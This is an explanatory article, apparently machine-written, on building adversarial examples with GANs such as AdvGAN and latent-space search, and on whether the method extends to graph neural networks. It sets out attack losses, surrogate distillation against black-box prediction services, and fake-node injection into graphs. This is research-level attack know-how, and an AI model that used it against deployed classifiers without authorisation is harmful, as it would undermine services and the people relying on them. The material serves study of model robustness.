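# Adversarial examples made with generative adversarial networks, and whether the method works on graph neural networks

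## Adversarial examples, generative adversarial networks and graph neural networks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though its true label stays the same. The standard example is a photograph with faint noise added, which looks the same to people but makes the classifier output a different label. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator learns to produce realistic data, and the discriminator learns to tell that data from real data. Researchers have combined the two ideas by training generators whose outputs look like real data and also make a classifier err. On images, this works well against undefended classifiers.

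Graph neural networks (GNNs) classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. Small changes can mislead these networks too, but researchers disagree about whether the GAN method works on them. Some report success with generators that output fake nodes. Others find that a GAN designed for images fails on graphs and must be redesigned. Other methods attack GNNs effectively without a GAN, so it is unclear what a GAN would add.

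### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel stays within its valid range. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to 0%, while random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors in the same network.

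Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number per pixel, and its sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the loss. FGSM changes all the pixels at once, each by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

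FGSM is a crude step, and a linear model helps explain why it works. Suppose the model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results. FGSM changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, but it shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an average weight magnitude of 0.1, the total shifts by 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. A shift of a quarter of the range from black to white is easy to see, though people can still read the digits.

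*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM favours speed over strength and does not search for the smallest change that would fool the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for a stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step moves the image back inside the set of permitted changes.

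That set is the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. For images, the usual budget lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. Researchers use the budget to meet the definition's requirement that the true label stay the same. They assume that a small enough change preserves the label, instead of checking thousands of altered images by eye. This assumption is reasonable for photographs but much less reliable for graphs.

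Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack feeds an altered input to a trained model. A poisoning attack alters the data the model will train on, so that the finished model is faulty. FGSM and PGD, as described here, are evasion attacks.

The attacker's access to the victim model, the classifier under attack, matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A common black-box approach is to train a surrogate model, attack it, and hope that the result also fools the victim. Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 22* mentions such attacks on proprietary classifiers from Amazon and Google, which the attackers could access only through a prediction service.

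Graph research uses the labels less consistently. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who lacks the victim's parameters but has its training labels, and so can train a surrogate on them. Nettack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), is gray-box by that definition. But *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classifies attacks that use a surrogate's gradients as black-box. Two "black-box" results may therefore assume quite different amounts of attacker knowledge.

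### What a GAN does, and what it does not do

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had no interest in fooling classifiers. They wanted a model that produces new data resembling a given collection, such as digits or faces. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Both networks train on one objective, in opposite directions:

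$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real data a high probability of being real, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated data a low one. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum. $G$ affects only the second term, and training adjusts it to lower that term by producing samples that $D$ rates as real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

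In practice, training alternates between one or more updates to $D$ and one update to $G$. Each update to $G$ uses a gradient that runs back through $D$ and then through the generated sample. For an image, this gradient gives the small change to each pixel that would make the image look more real. The gradient exists only if the sample can change smoothly, which is why the original paper stated that GANs cannot model discrete data. The links in a graph are discrete, since a link between two nodes is either present or absent.

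For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. If the generator matches the data exactly, this output is one half everywhere and the objective equals $\log\frac{1}{2} + \log\frac{1}{2} = -\log 4$, the lowest value any generator can reach against the best discriminator. But the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that with real networks, the objective is not convex in the generator's parameters or concave in the discriminator's, so the classical guarantees of convergence do not hold. Training can also fail if the generator is trained too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator then maps many different noise inputs to the same output.

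"Adversarial" in the name of a GAN refers to this contest between two networks. An ordinary GAN does not produce adversarial examples. For instance, a GAN trained on handwritten digits ideally generates a 7 that looks like any other 7, and a digit classifier should read it as a 7. The image may well fool the discriminator, but the discriminator only classifies images as real or generated, and the training involves no digit classifier.

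People have mixed the two up from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues already included a paragraph in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to separate them, but the mistake survived: Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, writes that "GANs are generative models that generate adversarial examples". A third use of the word does not help. Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a classifier on adversarial examples, and Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem too:

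$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

In this problem, $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\mathcal{S}$ is the budget. The classifier's parameters $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$ are optimized against each other, without a generator or discriminator. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes that all of these share the adversarial idea but have different objectives.

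Making adversarial examples with a GAN requires a victim model to attack. AdvGAN, a method for images, trains the generator with a loss that rewards both errors by the victim and acceptance by the discriminator. Another option is to train an ordinary generative model on harmless data, then search its noise inputs for one whose output the victim gets wrong. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes this second method and says it can get past some detectors because it need not produce an explicit perturbation.

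A discriminator gives the attacker a second way to keep the output plausible. A pixel budget limits how much an image may change, but not what it ends up looking like. The discriminator learns to test whether the result resembles real data, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks, describes it as keeping outputs normal in appearance. People can check a photograph by looking at it, but they can't see whether a citation graph of several thousand papers seems natural. The discriminator's test could therefore be more useful on graphs, or it could be measuring nothing that matters.

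### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and links, also called edges, between pairs of nodes. Each node can carry features. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* treats an image as a graph in which each pixel is a node with its red, green and blue values as features. But pixels sit on a regular grid, while in a general graph the number of neighbours can vary widely from node to node.

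Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and the feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. An attacker can change either matrix, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) divides the literature into attacks on $A$ and attacks on $X$, each with evasion and poisoning versions.

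GNNs perform several kinds of task. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes, usually after training on the known labels of a few others in the same graph. In link classification, more often called link prediction, it predicts whether two nodes are linked. In graph classification, it assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule whose atoms are the nodes. Most attack research concerns node classification. Jin and colleagues observed this in 2020, and *PEANUT* (2026) reports that this is still true of attacks that add nodes.

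The usual test datasets are two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer. Nodes are documents, links are citations, features record which words a document contains, and labels give its subject class. Cora has 2,708 nodes, 5,429 links and 7 classes; Citeseer has 3,327 nodes, 4,732 links and 6 classes. Both graphs are small and sparse. Documents average about four links in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer, so adding one link changes a typical node's surroundings substantially, even though that link is a tiny share of the whole graph.

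These sizes come from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, who introduced the model that most attack studies use as their victim. Each layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN) gives every node $i$ a new row of numbers:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} \, h_j W\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the current row of node $j$, which in the first layer is its row of $X$. The sum runs over the neighbours of node $i$, written $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and over node $i$ itself, so that its own features count. The two nodes' link counts, $d_i$ and $d_j$, each include one link from the node to itself. Each layer has its own weights $W$, which training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. In terms of the adjacency matrix, the rule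 sets every diagonal entry of $A$ to 1 and then divides the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$.

A standard GCN has two such layers, so its output for a node depends on every node within two links. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that doesn't use the links. Because the output depends on other nodes, an attacker can also change the label predicted for a node without altering the node itself.

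### How fake neighbours change a label

A small example shows the mechanism. Leave out the weights and $\sigma$, and let each node take the plain average of its own feature value and its neighbours'. A target node and its one neighbour both have the value 1, so the average is 1. Suppose the predicted class changes when the average falls below 0.5. The attacker now links fake nodes of value 0 to the target:

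| Fake neighbours | Average | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/2 = 1 | original |
| 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | original |
| 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | original |
| 3 | 2/5 = 0.4 | changed |

Adding the third fake node changes the target's predicted class, even though the target's own features and its link to the real neighbour are unchanged. In this attack, called node injection, the attacker adds nodes and links without changing the existing ones. This may be easier in practice than changing existing nodes or links, since opening new accounts on a social network is easier than editing someone else's.

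In this example, changing the class takes one more fake node with a real GCN than with a plain average. The web introduction *Graph Convolutional Networks* notes that a GCN's weights differ from those of a plain average. If each fake node links only to the target, the GCN's weighting gives 0.74, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.46 for one to four fake nodes, so the fourth changes the class. The real neighbour has few links, so its weight stays larger than an equal share.

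The average is harder to shift when the target has many neighbours. With twenty real neighbours of value 1, the plain average drops below 0.5 only when the attacker adds a twenty-second fake node. The attacker can also use more extreme features. A single fake node of value −1 would lower the average in the original example to 0.33. But a value that occurs nowhere else in the graph is easy to spot, and a discriminator might help by steering the generator towards features that real nodes have.

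Jin and colleagues give a general form for such attacks. The attacker looks for an altered graph $\hat{G} = (\hat{A}, \hat{X})$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat{G}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the victim $f$ gets the attacked nodes wrong. The attack is called evasion if the victim trains on the clean graph ($G' = G$) and poisoning if it trains on the altered graph ($G' = \hat{G}$). Poisoning is much harder to compute because every candidate change also changes the trained model. A typical budget is $\|\hat{A} - A\|_0 + \|\hat{X} - X\|_0 < \Delta$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. Node injection makes both matrices larger, so this sum no longer applies as written, and studies such as *JANUS*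 (2025) limit the number of fake nodes and links instead.

On images, a targeted attack tries to make the model predict a particular wrong label. In node classification, the term usually means an attack on chosen nodes, while a non-targeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole test set, as *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) explains. Some graph studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the victim model gets wrong, and others report the accuracy the model keeps, so a figure of 30% means a weak attack on the first measure but a strong one on the second.

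### Transfer, unseen inputs and carrying over

People use "generalises" in three unrelated senses when they describe an attack. One is transfer, in which an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. Every surrogate attack relies on transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on MNIST by making examples against each of six models and testing them on the other five. The examples caused error rates from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair of models, so transfer occurs but is unreliable.

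Whether a trained generator works on unseen inputs is a separate question from whether its attacks transfer to other models, and it arises only for attacks that learn. FGSM and PGD compute each image's perturbation from scratch. A generator trains on some images or nodes, and is useful largely because it can then handle new ones without further optimisation. It could do this perfectly against the model it was trained to attack and still produce nothing that fools another model. A generator can also produce fake nodes that fool several GNNs but be useless on any other target node.

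The dispute over GANs and graphs is about whether a technique developed on images also works on graphs. Jin and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that image attacks in general carry over. Graph structure is discrete, so gradients do not translate directly into permitted changes. Nodes depend on one another, so a change made for one target also affects its neighbours. And it is hard to measure whether a change to a graph is noticeable. Discreteness has not ruled out every image method, though, since one of the white-box attacks in their survey uses PGD to choose which links to add or delete.

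## How a GAN is trained to produce adversarial images

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, a GAN connected to the model it attacks. AdvGAN aims to fix two weaknesses of earlier attacks. Optimisation-based attacks ran a slow search for each image, and limiting pixel changes did not ensure that the result looked real. AdvGAN trains a generator once, which can then alter any image in a single pass, and uses a discriminator to keep the altered images realistic.

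Other attacks train an ordinary GAN without the victim model, then search the GAN's noise inputs for ones that produce adversarial images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes generators that output a perturbation from generators that output a whole adversarial image. The difference affects how to check that the true label has stayed the same.

### AdvGAN's networks and losses

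The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ as input, instead of noise, and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ with one number per pixel value. Adding the two gives the altered image $x + G(x)$, which goes to two other networks. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that the image is unaltered, and the victim $f$ classifies it. Training changes the generator and the discriminator but not the victim.

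The discriminator's real examples come from the same class as the original image. Suppose the attacker wants the victim model to classify a 7 as a 1. If the real examples included all digits, the generator could turn the 7 into a convincing 1, and the victim model's answer would be correct. Using only real 7s pushes the generator to keep the image looking like a 7.

The generator trains on three losses. In a targeted attack, where the victim should output a chosen wrong label $t$, the attack loss is

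$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x + G(x), t)\big]$$

Here $\ell_f$ measures how far the victim is from predicting $t$. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues calculated it from the victim's logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before turning them into probabilities. If $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered image, then

$$\ell_f = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i - f_t,\; 0\big)$$

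This is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's logit. It reaches zero once the target has the highest logit, because the victim model then outputs $t$ and a larger margin wouldn't change that.

The GAN loss is the ordinary GAN objective, with altered images in place of images made from noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(x_{\text{adv}})\big)\Big]$$

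Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image, $x + G(x)$.

The hinge loss penalises large perturbations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big]$$

The norm $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $c$ is a bound that the attacker chooses. Any perturbation within the bound has a hinge loss of zero. The full objective is a weighted sum:

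$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

Training adjusts the generator to lower this sum and the discriminator to raise it. Only the GAN loss depends on the discriminator, so the discriminator has the same task as in an ordinary GAN.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), compares AdvGAN with an earlier attack network that also generates perturbations but has no discriminator. The earlier network keeps its changes small with a simpler penalty, such as one on the norm. AdvGAN is a GAN attack because it adds a discriminator, so any advantage it has over a plain generator must come from that addition.

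### One generator update in numbers

Suppose the altered image gets a logit of 1.9 for the target class and 3.1 for the strongest other class, which is probably the true one. The discriminator gives the image a 0.3 probability of being unaltered. The perturbation has a norm of 2.5, the bound $c$ is 2, and both weights are 1.

| Loss | Calculation | Value | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3.1 − 1.9 | 1.2 | Higher target logit, lower rival logit |
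| GAN | log(1 − 0.3) | −0.36 | Higher discriminator output |
| Hinge | 2.5 − 2 | 0.5 | Smaller perturbation |

The sum is 1.34. It leaves out the other half of the GAN loss, $\log D(x)$, which does not involve the generator and so does not affect its update.

The attack loss pushes the generator to raise the target class's logit and lower the highest other logit until the target's is the largest. The GAN loss pushes it to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This term would fall to log(0.1) = −2.30 if the discriminator's output rose to 0.9. The hinge loss pushes the generator to shrink the perturbation when its norm is above 2, and has no effect otherwise.

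The update uses the gradient of the whole sum, which runs back through the victim and the discriminator to the pixels, and from there to the generator's parameters. FGSM also uses a pixel gradient from the victim, but only to change the current image. AdvGAN uses it to train a generator that will later handle other images, so it averages the loss over batches of images, with 128 per batch in the paper's experiments.

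Reducing one loss can increase another. Suppose a different perturbation has a norm of 2.9 and cuts the attack loss to 0.5, while the discriminator's output stays at 0.3. The hinge loss rises to 0.9, but the sum falls to 1.04, so training favours this perturbation even though it exceeds the bound by more. If the hinge weight $\beta$ were 3, the same change would raise the sum from 2.34 to 2.84, and training would not favour it.

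The hinge is therefore a soft limit, whereas PGD moves each image back inside the permitted set after every step. The hinge also applies to the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation, while the budget in the paper's experiments lets each MNIST pixel change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing four pixels from black to white gives a norm of only 2 but breaks the pixel limit, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within that limit and gives a norm of 8.4. An image that meets the hinge bound can still exceed the pixel budget, so the attacker needs a further step to enforce the budget, such as clipping the perturbation.

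Xiao and colleagues trained with a least-squares GAN loss instead of the logarithmic one, citing better results and more stable training. The generator's term in this loss is usually the squared difference between the discriminator's output and 1. An output of 0.3 gives 0.49 instead of −0.36, and the sum in the example becomes 2.19. The generator still lowers its loss by moving the discriminator's output towards 1.

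### Attacking without the victim's parameters

Training needs the victim model's gradients, so at that stage AdvGAN is a white-box attack. Afterwards the attacker needs only the generator, which takes a new image and outputs a perturbation without using the victim's gradients or querying it. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". They report that AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to alter 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack. These times exclude the generator's training, so FGSM is probably faster overall for an attacker with only a few images.

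The setting also assumes that the victim model stays the same. If its owner retrains it, the generator still produces perturbations for the old model, and these may not transfer to the new one.

An attacker who never has the victim's parameters needs a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues train one by distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. The attacker sends images to the black-box victim $b$, records its outputs and trains the surrogate $f$ to match them:

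$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the surrogate gives a low probability to what the victim predicts. The images came from outside the victim's training set, since a real attacker would probably not have that set.

In static distillation, the attacker trains the surrogate once and then trains AdvGAN against it. But the surrogate has learned to copy the victim only on ordinary images, and the generator produces unusual ones. The generator can therefore exploit flaws in the surrogate that the victim lacks.

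Dynamic distillation alternates between two steps. First, the attacker updates the generator and discriminator against the current surrogate. Then the attacker sends the altered images to the victim and trains the surrogate on the victim's outputs for both the original and the altered images. Suppose the generator produces a change that makes the surrogate classify a 7 as a 1, but the victim still classifies it as a 7. The second step trains the surrogate to classify the altered image as a 7 too. That change then no longer lowers the attack loss, so the generator has to produce a different one. Over many rounds, the surrogate comes to match the victim on the kind of images the generator produces.

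With static distillation on MNIST, the attack success rate was 87.3% against a victim model with the same architecture as the surrogate, but as low as 30.7% against victims with other architectures. Dynamic distillation raised the rate to at least 90% for every victim.

The black-box attack by Xiao and colleagues still depends partly on transfer, although they write that it does not. The attacker optimises against a surrogate and uses the result on the victim model, while repeatedly correcting the surrogate with the victim model's outputs. These corrections require new queries in every round, which an online service could limit or detect.

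### Searching the latent space of an ordinary GAN

The noise inputs of a GAN form its latent space. Each point $z$ in this space gives an image $G(z)$, and nearby points usually give similar images. An attacker can train a GAN on ordinary data, leave it unchanged, and search the latent space for a point whose image fools the victim model. The search doesn't use the discriminator, so the attacker relies on the generator having learned to produce a realistic image at any point the search reaches.

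Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start their search from a real image. A GAN turns noise into images but not images into noise, so they train an extra network, the inverter $I$, to find a latent point that approximately reproduces a given image. They then look for the closest point that changes the victim's prediction:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x)$$

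Their simpler method samples 5,000 random points very close to $I(x)$, tests the resulting images on the victim and widens the search a little each time none of them fools it. A second method first finds an image that fools the victim anywhere within a wide radius and then looks for closer ones, which makes it about four times faster. Both methods need only the victim's predictions, so they also work on random forests, which have no gradients. The changes they find look more like different handwriting than like noise. One search made a classifier label a 5 as a 3 by dimming the digit's vertical stroke.

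Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, do without an original image. Their generator takes a class label $y$ as well as noise, so the attacker can request a 7, and it trains alongside an auxiliary classifier $c$ that is separate from the victim. To make the victim output the wrong label $t$, the search minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid G(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid G(z,y))$$

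where $m$ is the number of values in $z$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term falls as the victim becomes more confident in $t$, and the last falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in $y$. The middle term keeps $z$ close to a random starting point $z^0$. It resembles a perturbation budget, but its purpose is variety, because without it the search might find the same image every time. The starting point is random noise, and nobody has labelled the image that it produces.

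Song and colleagues use the same argument to explain why the search succeeds that Goodfellow and colleagues used for FGSM. If the victim's score changes almost linearly with the latent values, many small shifts can add up to a different label. The latent space usually has fewer values than the image has pixels, but no pixel budget limits how far each latent value can move.

A recent version uses evolution instead of gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, start with a population of random latent vectors. They repeatedly select good ones, combine them and add random changes, for 400 generations in their best settings. They tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The more successful of their two scoring rules is

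$$f_2(z) = \big(1 - |p_1 - p_2|\big) + \big(1 - p_k\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the victim's two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is its probability for the class that the attacker requested. Suppose the attacker requests a 3. If the victim gives 0.98 to 3 and 0.01 to 9, the image scores 0.05. If it gives 0.60 to 9 and 0.30 to 3, the image scores 1.40. The maximum score of 2 goes to an image that the victim splits evenly between two wrong classes. Nothing in the rule rewards an image for still looking like a 3, so this depends entirely on the generator.

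Some methods fall between AdvGAN and latent-space search. Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, pre-train a GAN on ordinary images and then continue training it with an attack loss, so that it turns noise directly into adversarial images. This worked well when the two classes had similar outlines, such as pullovers and coats, but poorly for trousers and sneakers. *AT-GAN* (2019) also retrains a GAN's generator against a victim model. The training penalises the attack generator when its output moves away from that of a copy of the original generator, according to *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026), which uses the method.

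### Whether the true label stays the same

AdvGAN starts from a labelled image and limits the change, so its users can assume, as is usual, that a small change preserves the label. Song and colleagues point out that they cannot assume this because their images have no labelled original, so they had to ask people what each image showed.

They did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and took the majority vote of five workers per image. In one MNIST experiment, every image fooled the victim by design, so the workers' votes were needed only to check whether people saw the intended digit. People saw it in 86.6% of the images overall, but in only 48.3% of the intended 1s. In the other cases, the victim may have been right, or the image may not have shown a digit at all. The auxiliary classifier can't be used to settle this because, as *AT-GAN* notes, an image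 can satisfy it without looking realistic to people.

Zhao and colleagues do have an original image to compare against, but they measure closeness in latent space, where a short distance does not guarantee a small change to the picture. In one experiment, the classifier under attack distinguished churches from towers. Some searches changed its output from "church" to "tower" by turning a tree into a tower. If the picture now contains a tower, "tower" is not clearly a mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can alter the class, and they note that FGSM has the same problem when $\epsilon$ is large. In a small user study, they asked people whether the digits looked handwritten and which of two was closer to the original, but not which digit they saw.

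Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all of their images by eye, but they describe no study in which people labelled them. A similar experiment in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt this claim. It ran a genetic search through a GAN's latent space and had two people judge each image. With the larger of two step sizes, the search found 96 MNIST images that fooled the classifier, but people confirmed the intended digit in only 42 of them. On CIFAR-10, they confirmed the intended class in 5 of 69. These figures come from different GANs and classifiers, so they don't show that people would misclassify Nesmachnow and Toutouh's images, but they do show that a latent-space attack's success rate can be misleading if people haven't labelled the images.

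The generator's settings also affect how many of its images people accept. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) move latent vectors towards their average before generating images, which makes the images more typical. People accepted 44% of 25 MNIST images made without this step and 80% of 25 made at the best setting. The images also became less varied, so an attacker can find fewer kinds of error.

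Even when a tool starts from a labelled image, the altered image may no longer match the label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people assess images from five tools, including two that alter pixels directly, and found that the tools did not always preserve the label. So AdvGAN's assumption that the label stays the same can also fail, although its users can compare each altered image with the original.

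*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The method takes two reconstructions, one from before the latent change and one from after, and adds only the difference between them to the original image. Suppose a pixel is 0.80 in the original, 0.70 in the first reconstruction and 0.75 in the second. An ordinary latent-space attack would output 0.75, which includes the reconstruction error. This method adds the difference of 0.05 to the original and outputs 0.85. The attacker can then measure the change in pixels, as with AdvGAN.

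### What the method assumes about images

AdvGAN's gradients are useful because pixel values can change by small amounts. Storing an image rounds each value to one of 256 levels, but this moves it by at most half a level, while AdvGAN's experiments allowed changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and about 76 on MNIST. Graph links lack such intermediate values, but radio signals can also change smoothly, and *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) trains a generator and discriminator in the same alternating way to disturb them.

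Latent-space search depends less on smooth data. Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to sentences, by searching a continuous space and using a network to turn each point into text. They could do this because the method needs the victim model's predictions but not its gradients.

Both approaches also use many separate training images. MNIST has 60,000 and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so a discriminator trains on thousands of real examples of each class, and a generator trains on thousands of inputs before it is used on a new one. Altering one image does not change a trained victim model's predictions for the others, so AdvGAN can treat each image as a separate problem and average the losses. Node classification, by contrast, usually involves a single graph of linked nodes.

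Finally, people can judge whether the altered images look realistic. Xiao and colleagues showed workers pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This tests the discriminator independently, since people would notice if it had learned to accept images that look wrong.

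## How well GAN-made attacks work against image classifiers

In the 2018 tests, AdvGAN fooled ordinary image classifiers almost every time but rarely fooled classifiers trained to resist attacks. Trained generators have since become much better at fooling models they weren't trained against, but the strongest ones no longer use a discriminator like AdvGAN's. The best iterative attacks, which compute each image's perturbation from scratch over many steps, now outperform these generators.

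### AdvGAN on undefended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues used AdvGAN to attack three MNIST classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a ResNet and a larger Wide ResNet. None had any defence. When AdvGAN was trained with access to the target classifier's gradients, it fooled the Wide ResNet on 99.3% of images and reached a success rate of 98.3% on MNIST.

The black-box results depended heavily on whether the attacker trained the surrogate once (static distillation) or kept correcting it with new queries (dynamic distillation):

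| CIFAR-10 victim | Errors on unaltered images | Success, static distillation | Success, dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.6% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 5.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static rates are not far above the two victims' error rates without any attack. Xiao and colleagues do not state whether they excluded those errors, so the examples made against a fixed surrogate may hardly have transferred. AdvGAN's black-box success on CIFAR-10 therefore came from repeated queries to the victim. An attacker who cannot query the victim should expect a success rate closer to 10% than to 80%.

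Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3, a standard classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 100 larger photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set and chose a random wrong label for the classifier to output for each one. All 100 attacks succeeded, although no pixel value could change by more than 0.01, which is less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels. With so few images, the true success rate could be as low as about 97%.

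The human study used these images. Fifty workers made 500 choices and picked the altered photograph 49.4% of the time, with a reported margin of about 2 points. This is good evidence that the images look natural, but weaker evidence that the discriminator is the reason. A change of under 3 brightness levels is hard to see whatever its pattern, and the workers did not judge images from any other attack at the same budget.

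### Why the defence tests are weak evidence

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN against three forms of adversarial training. The simplest uses FGSM examples. Ensemble adversarial training adds FGSM examples made against other models, and iterative adversarial training uses PGD examples. AdvGAN's success rates against the defended models ranged from 5.6% on an MNIST classifier to 29.5% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. AdvGAN beat both FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 comparisons.

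The results for the ResNet show the pattern:

| Defence | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 13.1% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| Ensemble training | 10.0% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| Iterative training | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |

Xiao and colleagues took these numbers as a sign that AdvGAN resists defences better than other attacks. There are several reasons to doubt this.

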